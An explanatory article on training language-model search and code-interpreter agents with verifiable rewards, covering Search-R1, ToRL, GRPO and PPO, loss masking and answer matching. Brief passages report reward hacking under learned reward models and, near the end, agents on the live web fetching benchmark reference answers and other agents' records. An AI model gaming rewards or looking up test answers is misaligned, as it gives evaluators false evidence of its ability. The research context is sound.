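# Training search and tool-using agents with verifiable rewards, and what to do when answers cannot be checked

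## How a checkable answer trains a language-model agent

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and an update makes whatever scored well more likely. Developers of large language models first used it to make replies that human raters liked better. Since early 2025, many of them have also used it to train agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, read the results, and continue until they answer or act. For many of these agents, the score comes from an automatic check on the end result, such as whether the final answer matches a stored one or whether a program passes its tests.

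The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In earlier language-model training, an episode consisted of one prompt and one reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's episode as a sequence of steps in which the model has access to only part of its surroundings and some of what it writes affects them. Ordinary text, such as a line of reasoning, changes nothing outside the model, but a search query fetches new information, and a command may alter a file or a web page.

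### One attempt at a two-hop question

To answer the question "Which president nominated the author of the memoir *My Beloved World* to the US Supreme Court?", a search agent needs two linked facts, and it must find the author's name before it can usefully search for the president. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search agent works, and under its set-up an attempt at this question would run roughly as follows.

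The model writes a little reasoning, then makes a tool call by writing a query, such as "author of My Beloved World", between markers that a surrounding program detects. The program halts the model, runs the query against a copy of Wikipedia, pastes the top five passages into the text and lets the model continue. One passage names Sonia Sotomayor. The model writes a second query about her nomination, receives more passages, and writes its answer, "President Barack Obama", between another pair of markers. This whole sequence, from the first reasoning to the answer, is called a rollout, or trajectory. A rollout is limited to ten turns or 8,192 tokens, and it scores zero if it has no answer.

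The agent receives its reward only after it has answered. A few lines of code extract the answer and compare it with the reference answer stored with the question, here "Barack Obama". The rest of the rollout, including the two queries, doesn't affect the reward. This is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt based on how it ended. A process reward would score the steps along the way, for instance by crediting the first query for finding the right page. Outcome rewards are much easier to build, but they don't show which steps helped. That is a real drawback in a rollout with a dozen tool calls, and in 2025 Zhang and colleagues considered the problem of dividing credit among the calls largely unsolved.

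There are two common ways to make the comparison, and they disagree about this very answer. Both go back to a reading-comprehension test, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented in *SQuAD*, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if what remains is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. "President Barack Obama" has a word too many, so it gets 0. Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the answer's three words occur in the reference, a precision of 2/3, and both of the reference's words occur in the answer, a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

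2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Partial credit forgives the harmless title. It also forgives things it shouldn't: "Michelle Obama" would earn 0.5.

### Where the reward can come from

Before automatic checks became common, rewards usually came from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict which response people would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. The approach works for any request on which people have preferences, whether it is for a poem or a sum. But the comparisons are expensive, and the reward model only approximates people's preferences. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy keeps changing during training, so its text becomes less and less like the text on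 which the reward model learned. The reward model's scores then become less reliable, and the policy can drift toward responses that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed check, such as whether an answer matches a reference, code passes a test, or an agent reaches a goal state in a piece of software. The same answer therefore gets the same score throughout training. Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) chose rule-based checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. RLVR can only be used on tasks for which such a check exists.

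A third option is a model judge, a language model instructed to score or compare responses. Some judges are given the reference answer and only have to decide whether a response means the same thing. Such a judge would very likely accept "President Barack Obama", and although it can make mistakes, the reference sets the standard of correctness. Other judges have no reference and must also decide what counts as correct.

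*DeepSeek-R1* describes a judge that works without a supplied reference answer. To train a reward model for helpfulness, the developers had an earlier DeepSeek model write its own answer to a request and then compare two other answers with it. They ran each comparison four times, randomizing the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour a response for its position, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Because the judge's own answer serves as the reference, gaps in its knowledge carry over into the reward. The developers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For long reports and other open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, which narrows its task without supplying an answer.

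### From scores to an update

The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than expected, and it sets the direction and size of the change to the model. A reward of 1 therefore changes the model much more on a question it nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, gets the expectation from a simple source. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt competes with the others:

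advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose five rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each failure has (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of those in the failures a quarter as strongly. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a pointless query in the successful rollout is reinforced as much as the decisive one. The hope is that, over thousands of questions, pointless queries appear about as often in failures as in successes and the effects cancel. Loss masking excludes the search engine's passages from the calculation because the model did not write them. Without it,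 the model would also be trained to reproduce text from Wikipedia.

Now suppose all five rollouts are wrong and earn 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all five are correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant, DAPO, which drops such questions and samples others in their place.

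Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, gets its expected reward from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which reads a partial rollout and predicts the reward to come. The advantage then measures how far the result beat the prediction, and it can differ from token to token, which in principle gives finer-grained feedback. In practice, the second network uses a lot of memory, and predicting the reward is hard when the only score arrives at the end and the model may still revise everything it has written. *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two algorithms on competition mathematics and found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. On that evidence, GRPO is preferable mostly because it needs less memory and less tuning.

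### The road to 2025

The loop of reasoning, tool call and result is older than this way of training it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) produced the loop without training, by placing six hand-written examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions, this scored 27.4% exact match, below the 29.4% the same model scored when reasoning without search. But when the researchers trained smaller models to imitate 3,000 successful rollouts, the loop became the best of the four methods they tried. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught a model when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar from a handful of demonstrations per tool, with the model producing most of its own training data. Both approaches taught the model to continue a pattern and did not reward it for solving the task.

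The reward method was developed in mathematics. The first version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, and gave RLVR its name. The gains on grade-school word problems were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's score to the check gave worse results on those problems and made results noisier.

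*DeepSeek-R1* took the idea further with R1-Zero, a model that skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model imitates examples. R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero had no tools, but in March 2025 *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *ReSearch* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of training to models with a search engine.

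### Why known answers suit the method, and what they require

The most obvious advantage of a string comparison is that it takes almost no compute, and this kind of training needs an enormous number of scores. R1-Zero produced 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs, far too many for human raters to score. A fixed check also applies the same standard throughout training.

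RLVR also doesn't require anyone to write example rollouts. Jin and colleagues note that good ones are hard to obtain at scale, since each requires working through a question with the tool and recording every step. RLVR needs only questions with answers, which researchers had been collecting for years. Jayadas and colleagues trained on 19,968 such questions from a single dataset.

An outcome reward also leaves the model free to choose how many searches to make and how to phrase them. In the longest of the Jayadas runs with a pure token-F1 reward, the average number of tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while accuracy rose, though the reward had no term for length. The researchers suspect the token limit caused the drop, since a rollout that hits it scores zero. With the same freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, which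 did not lower its score. For the released model, DeepSeek went back to collecting several thousand examples of readable reasoning.

All this assumes that the reference answer is correct, but Yao and colleagues found HotpotQA questions whose stored answers had gone out of date. An agent that found the current answer to such a question would lose reward.

The check must also accept every correct answer, which is where simple matching is weakest. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly, mostly because of inessential words such as "movement of the" before "monsoon trough". Yao and colleagues examined 50 of their agent's failures by hand and attributed 29% to correct answers that did not match the label. That sample is small and comes from one dataset, but the result is consistent with *Tulu 3*, which found that extracting the final answer more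 flexibly sometimes changed scores on competition mathematics by up to 10 points. Rejecting a correct answer does more harm in training than in a test, because the update pushes the model away from a correct rollout. Developers may leave out tasks that have no dependable check, as DeepSeek did with mathematical proofs.

Finally, the model has to succeed occasionally before training starts, because a group of rollouts that all score zero, like the five above, gives it nothing to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and early in their runs a little under 5% of rollouts matched exactly. If every question had that success rate, nearly four in five groups of five rollouts would contain no success. With groups of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used, the share would be a little under half. Partial credit can also help, because it scores a near miss above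 nonsense. After at most 180 steps, the runs with an exact-match reward averaged 0.271 exact match on held-out questions, compared with 0.305 and 0.307 for two rewards built on token-F1 and 0.092 for the untrained model. The exact-match reward came last with all three random seeds. Sparse rewards are a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not record how often all the rollouts in a group scored the same, and one exact-match run recovered to 0.318 when trained for longer.

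Reinforcement learning is easier to start with larger models. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of its result to the base model, which was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. If a model never produces a sequence of searches that works, reinforcement learning has nothing to select.

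## Search-R1: learning to search from exact-match answers

Search-R1 runs a language model about a quarter of a million times through the kind of search loop that answered the Sotomayor question, and rewards it only when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. Jin and colleagues released it in March 2025, two months after *DeepSeek-R1*, and researchers were still using it as a baseline for new search agents in 2026. It adds only three things to DeepSeek's method: a short prompt, a search engine over a copy of Wikipedia, and a rule about which parts of the text the model should learn from.

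### The search loop

Every rollout starts with the same short instruction. The model must reason between "think" tags whenever it gets new information. If it lacks knowledge, it can write a query between "search" tags, and once it needs no more information, it puts the answer between "answer" tags without explanation. Jin and colleagues gave no advice on how to reason or when a search is worthwhile, so they could see which habits came from training.

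The loop then runs as it did for the Sotomayor question, except that each search returns three passages, which the program pastes between "information" tags. If the model ends its text without a query or an answer, the program appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.

Each pass through this loop uses one action, and a rollout is limited to four. The instruction allows any number of searches, but answering also takes an action, so a rollout has room for only three searches. A rollout that searches a fourth time has no action left for the answer and scores zero.

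In one rollout from the paper, the trained model was asked for the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. It searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, for McComb's location, before giving the correct answer. A model trained without a search engine assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its answer. It could equally be a wasted step, because the model wrote that it still needed to find McComb's city and state, which were both in the passage it had just read.

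The reward depends only on exact match, so "McComb, MS" would have scored zero. Search-R1 has no separate reward for using the tags correctly, because the trained models did so anyway. Broken tags can already lose the model its reward, since the program can't run a query or find the answer without them.

### The objective and the loss mask

Training looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward on the rollouts it produces together with the search engine, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. In symbols, it maximises

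E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R) )

In this objective, x is a training question, y is a whole rollout and r is the reward. π_θ is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. E is the average over questions and over rollouts from the current policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β weights the penalty for that difference, at only 0.001 here. The new element is R, the search engine. The passages it returns become part of y, although the policy doesn't control their wording.

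PPO, the default algorithm in Search-R1, works toward this goal token by token. For each rollout it maximises the average, over all tokens t with I(t) = 1, of

min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) · A_t )

A_t is the token's advantage. ρ_t is the token's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping keeps one batch from changing the model too much. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 in the rollout, raising it above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further.

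The loss mask I(t) equals 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from retrieved passages. Without it, passages could make up much of the text the model trains on, since the settings allow 500 tokens each for retrieved content and for a response. The model still reads the passages and bases its next words on them. The mask also applies to the KL penalty.

Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average exact match over seven test sets from 0.343 to 0.431, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.262 to 0.303. The larger model did better with the mask on every test set, and the smaller one on five of the seven. A 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary retrieval and no training scored 0.304, so without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model loses more than two-thirds of its lead over that baseline.

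### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues trained models from Qwen2.5, a family that the Chinese company Alibaba makes free to download. Their main experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), each in two versions. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions. The training questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google. Training ran on one machine with eight GPUs for 500 steps of 512 rollouts each. That is 256,000 rollouts, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero needed.

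Three of the test sets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) mostly ask for a single fact. The other four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) contain multi-hop questions. The training questions came only from NQ and HotpotQA. For retrieval, every method used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the same search engine, which ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the query.

In the table below, ordinary retrieval means that the question itself is used for one search, and an untrained model answers from the passages found. Search-o1 prompts an untrained model to search while it reasons. The scores are averages over the seven test sets.

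| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no training | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Search-o1 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1, base | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The paper's headline results are relative improvements over ordinary retrieval of 41% at 7B and 20% at 3B. The score rose from 0.304 to 0.431 at 7B, which is just under 13 more correct answers per hundred questions, and from 0.270 to 0.325 at 3B, which is five or six more. Even the 7B model failed to match the reference answer on more than half of the questions. These figures are for the better version at each size, which was the base model at 7B and the instruct model at 3B.

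Part of such a gain could come from learning the format of the reference answers, because Search-R1 had practised giving short answers that match exactly and the untrained models had not. But the model trained on the same questions without search had the same practice and reached only 0.276 at 7B. *ReSearch* evaluated a similar system using both exact match and a model judge that compared each answer with the reference for meaning. Over four multi-hop test sets, its 7B instruct model beat the best untrained method by an average of 15 points on exact match and 17 points according to the judge. If the model had mostly learned the right answer format, its lead should have shrunk under the judge.

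The 7B Search-R1 model's lead over ordinary retrieval was largest on multi-hop questions, where ordinary retrieval is weak. It scored 0.432 on Bamboogle, compared with 0.208 for ordinary retrieval, and 0.196 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.058. Its lead was only 0.05 to 0.07 on TriviaQA and PopQA, the single-fact datasets it had not trained on.

The 3B results are more mixed than the averages suggest. On the three single-fact sets, the instruct model did no better than ordinary retrieval, averaging 0.421 against 0.426. The base model beat retrieval on those sets but was only slightly ahead on the multi-hop ones, with 0.174 against 0.152. On Bamboogle, Search-o1 scored 0.320, ahead of the instruct model's 0.264 and the base model's 0.088. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the instruct model was seven answers behind, which could be chance. The base model got 11 answers right to Search-o1's 40,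 a gap too large to be chance.

A likely reason is that the base model didn't learn to search repeatedly. When Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 3B base model with GRPO, it tended to search only once (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*). Some of Search-R1's developers later fixed the problem by adding a small reward for correct format, which raised this model's average from 0.303 to 0.389 (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*).

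The 7B base model learned to search more during training. Its responses became shorter over the first 100 steps as it dropped filler words, then grew longer as it made more searches. The reward has no term for searching, so the model should learn to search only if searching leads to more correct answers. The follow-up tested this by training with different search engines. When the engine returned random passages, the 7B base model soon stopped using it and ended with an average score of 0.241. With an older engine that matches keywords, it searched more and more often to make up for poor results and reached 0.352. With the engine from the original experiments, it made a moderate number of searches and reached 0.430.

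The number of passages per search mattered too. Jin and colleagues got an average of 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suspect that one passage often misses the needed fact, while five bring in irrelevant text and may even train the model not to rely on what it retrieves.

### Were PPO and GRPO comparable?

Jin and colleagues concluded that PPO and GRPO reach similar final rewards and performance. Their test scores support this for three of the four models, where GRPO was about one point ahead. The 7B instruct model, for example, scored 0.396 with GRPO and 0.385 with PPO. But the 7B base model scored 0.431 with PPO and only 0.350 with GRPO, and the headline 41% figure comes from that PPO score. With GRPO alone, the best 7B average would have been 0.396, which is 9 points ahead of ordinary retrieval instead of 13.

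The conclusion also omits how the GRPO runs ended. GRPO learned faster at first, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO remained stable. When a run collapsed, the researchers used the last stable checkpoint, and they saved checkpoints only every 100 steps. A GRPO score may therefore come from a much shorter run than the PPO score it is compared with. Larger groups of rollouts led to lower test scores. The 7B base model averaged 0.410 with one rollout per question, 0.363 with three and 0.350 with five. A single rollout has no group to be compared with, so in that case GRPO reduces to the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE.

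Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Many failed rollouts begin with a good search. By step 140 of one run, the first query in about 60% of failed rollouts returned the same documents as the first query in a successful one. GRPO makes those queries less likely because the final answer was wrong, and this also makes successful rollouts less likely because they begin in much the same way. Training on many questions did not cancel out this effect. Correct rollouts were already becoming less probable while the reward was still rising. Improbable text produces larger updates, so the decline sped up until the model wrote nonsense.

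Their remedy penalizes an update for making the model's actions less likely in a rollout that scored at least the group average. With this penalty, GRPO raised the 7B base model to 0.480, above PPO's 0.431, while still rewarding only a correct final answer. GRPO's poor result in the original table therefore seems to have come from unstable training, and comparing rollouts within a group can work well for search.

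The cause of the instability is less settled. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes it to a growing gap between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the rollouts. Penalising that gap gave scores 10.6 points above the Search-R1 baseline. Other researchers point to numerical errors or sparse rewards, according to a review in *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *CIGPO* (2026) describes a run on HotpotQA in which every rollout eventually broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2. All the advantages were then zero, so the model could not recover. Several of these problems may occur together, which would explain why such different remedies help.

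### ReSearch and R1-Searcher

Two other systems from March 2025, ReSearch and R1-Searcher, trained models to search in much the same way but with different rewards. ReSearch uses a single stage of GRPO and rewards the final answer by its token-F1 score. A rollout with no matching words still gets 0.1 if its format is correct.

*ReSearch* also masks retrieved text, but it provides five passages per search and trains on 19,938 questions from MuSiQue alone. Its 7B instruct model scored 0.435 on HotpotQA and Search-R1's 7B base model scored 0.433, even though only Search-R1 had trained on that dataset. ReSearch scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.476 against 0.382), and the two were within 0.03 of each other on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. These results suggest that learning to search on one set of questions helps with others, but the systems differ in too many ways to show which reward is better.

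R1-Searcher splits training into two stages. The first rewards the model for using the search engine, whether or not its answer is right, so that it quickly learns how to make a search call. The second adds a reward for the answer. Search-R1 trains the model to search and to answer at the same time, using only the reward for the final answer, which is slow if the model rarely searches at first.

Jin and colleagues saw that problem in their follow-up when they trained a 7B model that already specialised in step-by-step reasoning. The model was slow to start calling the search engine. Under PPO, it ended with an average score of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the ordinary base model. Under GRPO, its training collapsed and it scored only 0.100. A first stage like R1-Searcher's makes sense for this kind of model, although they did not test one.

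### What the set-up assumes

Search-R1's reward depends on short answers. Search-R1 instructs the model to leave out explanations, because an explanation between the answer tags would make the match fail. String comparison works for a name, a date or a place, but not for paragraphs, since two good paragraphs on the same subject will almost never be identical.

The reward also assumes that each question has one correct answer, worded in one way or a few listed ways. One of the paper's sample questions asks what profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common, and the reference answer is "musician". "Musicians" would score zero, and so would "singer", although both men sing. In *ReSearch*, the 7B instruct model scored 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% from the judge, so nearly a third of the answers the judge accepted did not match exactly.

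Finally, the search engine covers a fixed set of documents, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The copy is about as old as the training questions, so its passages mostly agree with the stored answers. The same query always returns the same passages, and searches cost almost nothing. On the live web, facts change and pages contradict each other.

The model can apply what it learns to a better search engine. In the follow-up by Jin and colleagues, a model trained on the Wikipedia copy scored 0.424 on Bamboogle with its usual engine and 0.560 with Google Search. On a sample of short factual questions from SimpleQA, switching to Google raised its score from 0.265 to 0.603. The switch made almost no difference on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These tests show that the model can use live search results to answer short questions, but not that it would respond well to other kinds of requests.

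### How later search agents changed the recipe

By 2026, developers often had a model imitate successful rollouts before starting reinforcement learning, a step that Search-R1 skipped. In *IterSynth* (2026), an 8B model first imitated about 10,000 rollouts from a much larger model that had searched the live web. The developers kept only rollouts that ended in a verifiably correct answer. They therefore used reference answers both to select rollouts for imitation and to provide the reward during reinforcement learning.

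This first step changes how much the model has left to learn from the reward. In *KnowGPO*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8B model on example rollouts, then compared several ways of training it further. The fine-tuned model scored 30.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese web-search questions. GRPO with a reward for the final answer raised the score to 32.9%. Their method, which also gives credit for each needed fact the agent finds, reached 38.8%. They note that most search agents still train on a single right-or-wrong reward for the final answer.

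Rollouts have also become far longer. Search-R1 allowed 4,096 tokens, while *SearchArt* (2026) fine-tunes a 27B model on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, again masking the tool output, and then applies reinforcement learning. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that may call tools hundreds of times for one question, producing more text than fits into the model's context. When the text gets too long, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary.

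Each rollout is then a series of pieces that share one reward, given at the end. If training averaged over each piece, a token in a piece of 1,000 tokens would count three times as much as one in a piece of 3,000. Pang and colleagues therefore weight each piece by its length. They mask the summaries as well as the tool output, so the agent learns only from its reasoning and actions.

Their training questions are synthetic, and the developers check that each appears to have only one answer. With this recipe, a 9B model answered 61.6% of the questions on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2%. BrowseComp's questions are much harder than those in Search-R1's test sets, but they still have short, known answers.

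An agent tested on the live web may find the test itself. Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving reference answers from copies of benchmarks and reading records of other agents' attempts. Their test program blocks known sources of such material and filters search queries that name a benchmark. A closed set of documents avoids most of this, and some developers still prefer one for training. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its research agent on a fixed collection and uses the live web for three of its four tests. Its reward is exact match plus 0.1 for a well-formed answer, very close to the one Search-R1 used in March 2025.

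## ToRL: learning to use a code interpreter from maths answers

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), which appeared in the same month as Search-R1, applied the same kind of training to a code interpreter, a separate program that runs the model's Python code. The model can write code while it works on competition maths problems, and the reward again depends only on the final answer. Language models often make mistakes in long calculations, whereas an interpreter does the arithmetic exactly and can try thousands of cases in a second.

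### Choosing problems with checkable answers

Li and colleagues started from three public collections of competition problems. They removed proof problems and questions with ambiguous criteria for a correct answer, which a simple check couldn't score, leaving 75,149 problems. They then used LIMR, a selection method they had developed earlier, to pick 28,740 of balanced difficulty. The balance matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves.

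Even a problem with one correct answer can be hard to score. Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 14B maths model with a Python interpreter (*rStar2-Agent*, 2025). They found that standard checking programs have trouble recognising (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a) as the same expression, so they kept only problems with integer answers. For their largest source, they also had another model attempt each problem 16 times and kept the problem only if at least two attempts matched the stored answer. This removes problems whose stored answers are wrong, but also removes problems with correct stored answers that were too hard for the other model. They ended up with 42,000 of more than 100,000 candidate problems.

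Proof checkers make it possible to reward many of the proofs that a training set like ToRL's had to leave out. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a checker can verify every step, and the result can serve as a reward just as a matching number can. The checker only establishes that the proof follows from the rules, so a person or another program still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

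### The code loop

The prompt instructs the model to combine ordinary reasoning with programs and to put its final answer in a box. When the model finishes a block of code, the system pauses it, runs the code and inserts the printed output, and the model continues from there. If the code fails, the model receives the last line of the error message, such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined". Li and colleagues cut the rest, which includes irrelevant file paths.

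The code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the training program. Li and colleagues first tried a faster interpreter without that isolation, but a bad memory access in the model's code could have crashed the whole training run. As in Search-R1, loss masking excludes the tool's output from the training update.

ToRL lets the model run code at most C times in one rollout. Once the model reaches this limit, the system ignores further code and the model has to finish in text. The main experiments set C to 1.

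In one rollout, running a program once changed the model's answer. Three people had taken 12 numbered balls, and the problem asked which other three balls one of them held. The model first reasoned in words and chose 2, 10 and 13, although no ball was numbered 13. It then wrote a program to check this, got 3, 10 and 12, and gave those as its answer.

ToRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as Search-R1's rewards of 1 and 0, because the advantage formula cancels the difference. Training started from base models, with no examples to imitate, and used 16 rollouts per problem.

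### Results in March 2025

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The table compares their 7B model with others built on the same base model. SimpleRL-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning without a tool. The instruct model is Alibaba's, and when given an interpreter it was also allowed one execution per problem. All five test sets contain competition problems, and AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Scores are percentages.

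| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, no interpreter | 10.0 | 16.7 | 74.8 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| Instruct, with interpreter | 26.7 | 16.7 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 33.3 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| ToRL-7B | 43.3 | 30.0 | 82.2 | 49.9 | 75.0 | 56.1 |

ToRL-7B's five scores average 56.1, which is 8.7 points above the instruct model with an interpreter. The paper gives the average as 62.1 and the gain as 14.7 points, and Li and colleagues had posted no corrected version by January 2026. The figure to use is 56.1, since it follows from the individual scores. The 1.5B model gained 9.2 points, slightly more than the 7B model, although the paper's averages put its gain at 7.2 points, about half the 14.7 given for the 7B model. The 7.2 is too low because the paper gives the 1.5B instruct model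 with an interpreter an average of 41.3, when its five scores average 39.3.

ToRL-7B made one attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME24 and solved 13 (43.3%), compared with 8 for the instruct model with an interpreter. Luck can affect scores on a set this small, but later comparisons give similar results. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists ToRL-7B at 40.2% on AIME24 and 27.9% on AIME25, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 43.3% but gives 65.0% on AMC23, ten points lower than the original paper.

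During the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors. This may not mean the model discovered how useful code is, because *Spurious Rewards* reports a similar rise in Qwen2.5-Math models whose rewards had little or nothing to do with correctness. The share of their responses that reasoned in code rose from 65% to over 90%, even though nothing executed the code. Random rewards also raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

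Researchers still disagree about why this happens, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). One explanation is that clipping in GRPO amplifies habits the model already has. Another is that the model saw the test during pretraining, which would explain why it can reconstruct more than half of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME25. ToRL's lead on AIME25, where it solved nine problems and the instruct model solved five, is therefore better evidence than its MATH500 score. Its 14-point lead on AIME24 over reinforcement learning without an interpreter is also better evidence, because a habit of reasoning in code could have helped the model trained without an interpreter too.

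### The cost of a second execution

Raising C from 1 to 2 improved the 1.5B model's average accuracy by about two points, but it lengthened the average training step from 237 to 288 seconds because the GPUs sit idle while code runs. Most of the added time comes from the first code execution, although Li and colleagues present the increase from 1 to 2 as a severe trade-off. A step without any code execution took 118 seconds, so the first execution doubled the time and the second added about a fifth.

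Better software has since reduced this delay. Many early systems ran no code until the model had written the next step of every rollout in the batch. Jiang and colleagues run each program as soon as it is ready, which cut the time for generating a batch of maths rollouts from 87 to 66 seconds. Shang and colleagues built a service that handles up to 45,000 executions per training step and returns each result in 0.3 seconds on average.

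More executions don't help equally on all problems. When Xue and colleagues raised the limit on turns from one to five and then to ten, scores improved on MATH500 but not clearly on AIME24.

### Why penalising failed code didn't help

Code ran successfully more often in ToRL's correct responses than in its wrong ones. Li and colleagues therefore tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for any response with code that failed to run. This did not improve the 1.5B model's performance. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple code, which rarely fails but is less likely to solve the problem.

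The way GRPO computes advantages makes that suspicion plausible. Suppose all the rollouts for a problem are correct, but half of them include a failed program. Every advantage would be zero without the penalty, but the penalty makes the rewards 1 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the rollouts without errors get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. The update then pushes the model away from correct solutions that recovered from an error as strongly as it would push it away from wrong answers in a group where half the answers are correct. If all the rollouts are wrong, those that avoided errors, perhaps by writing no code, can get a positive advantage.

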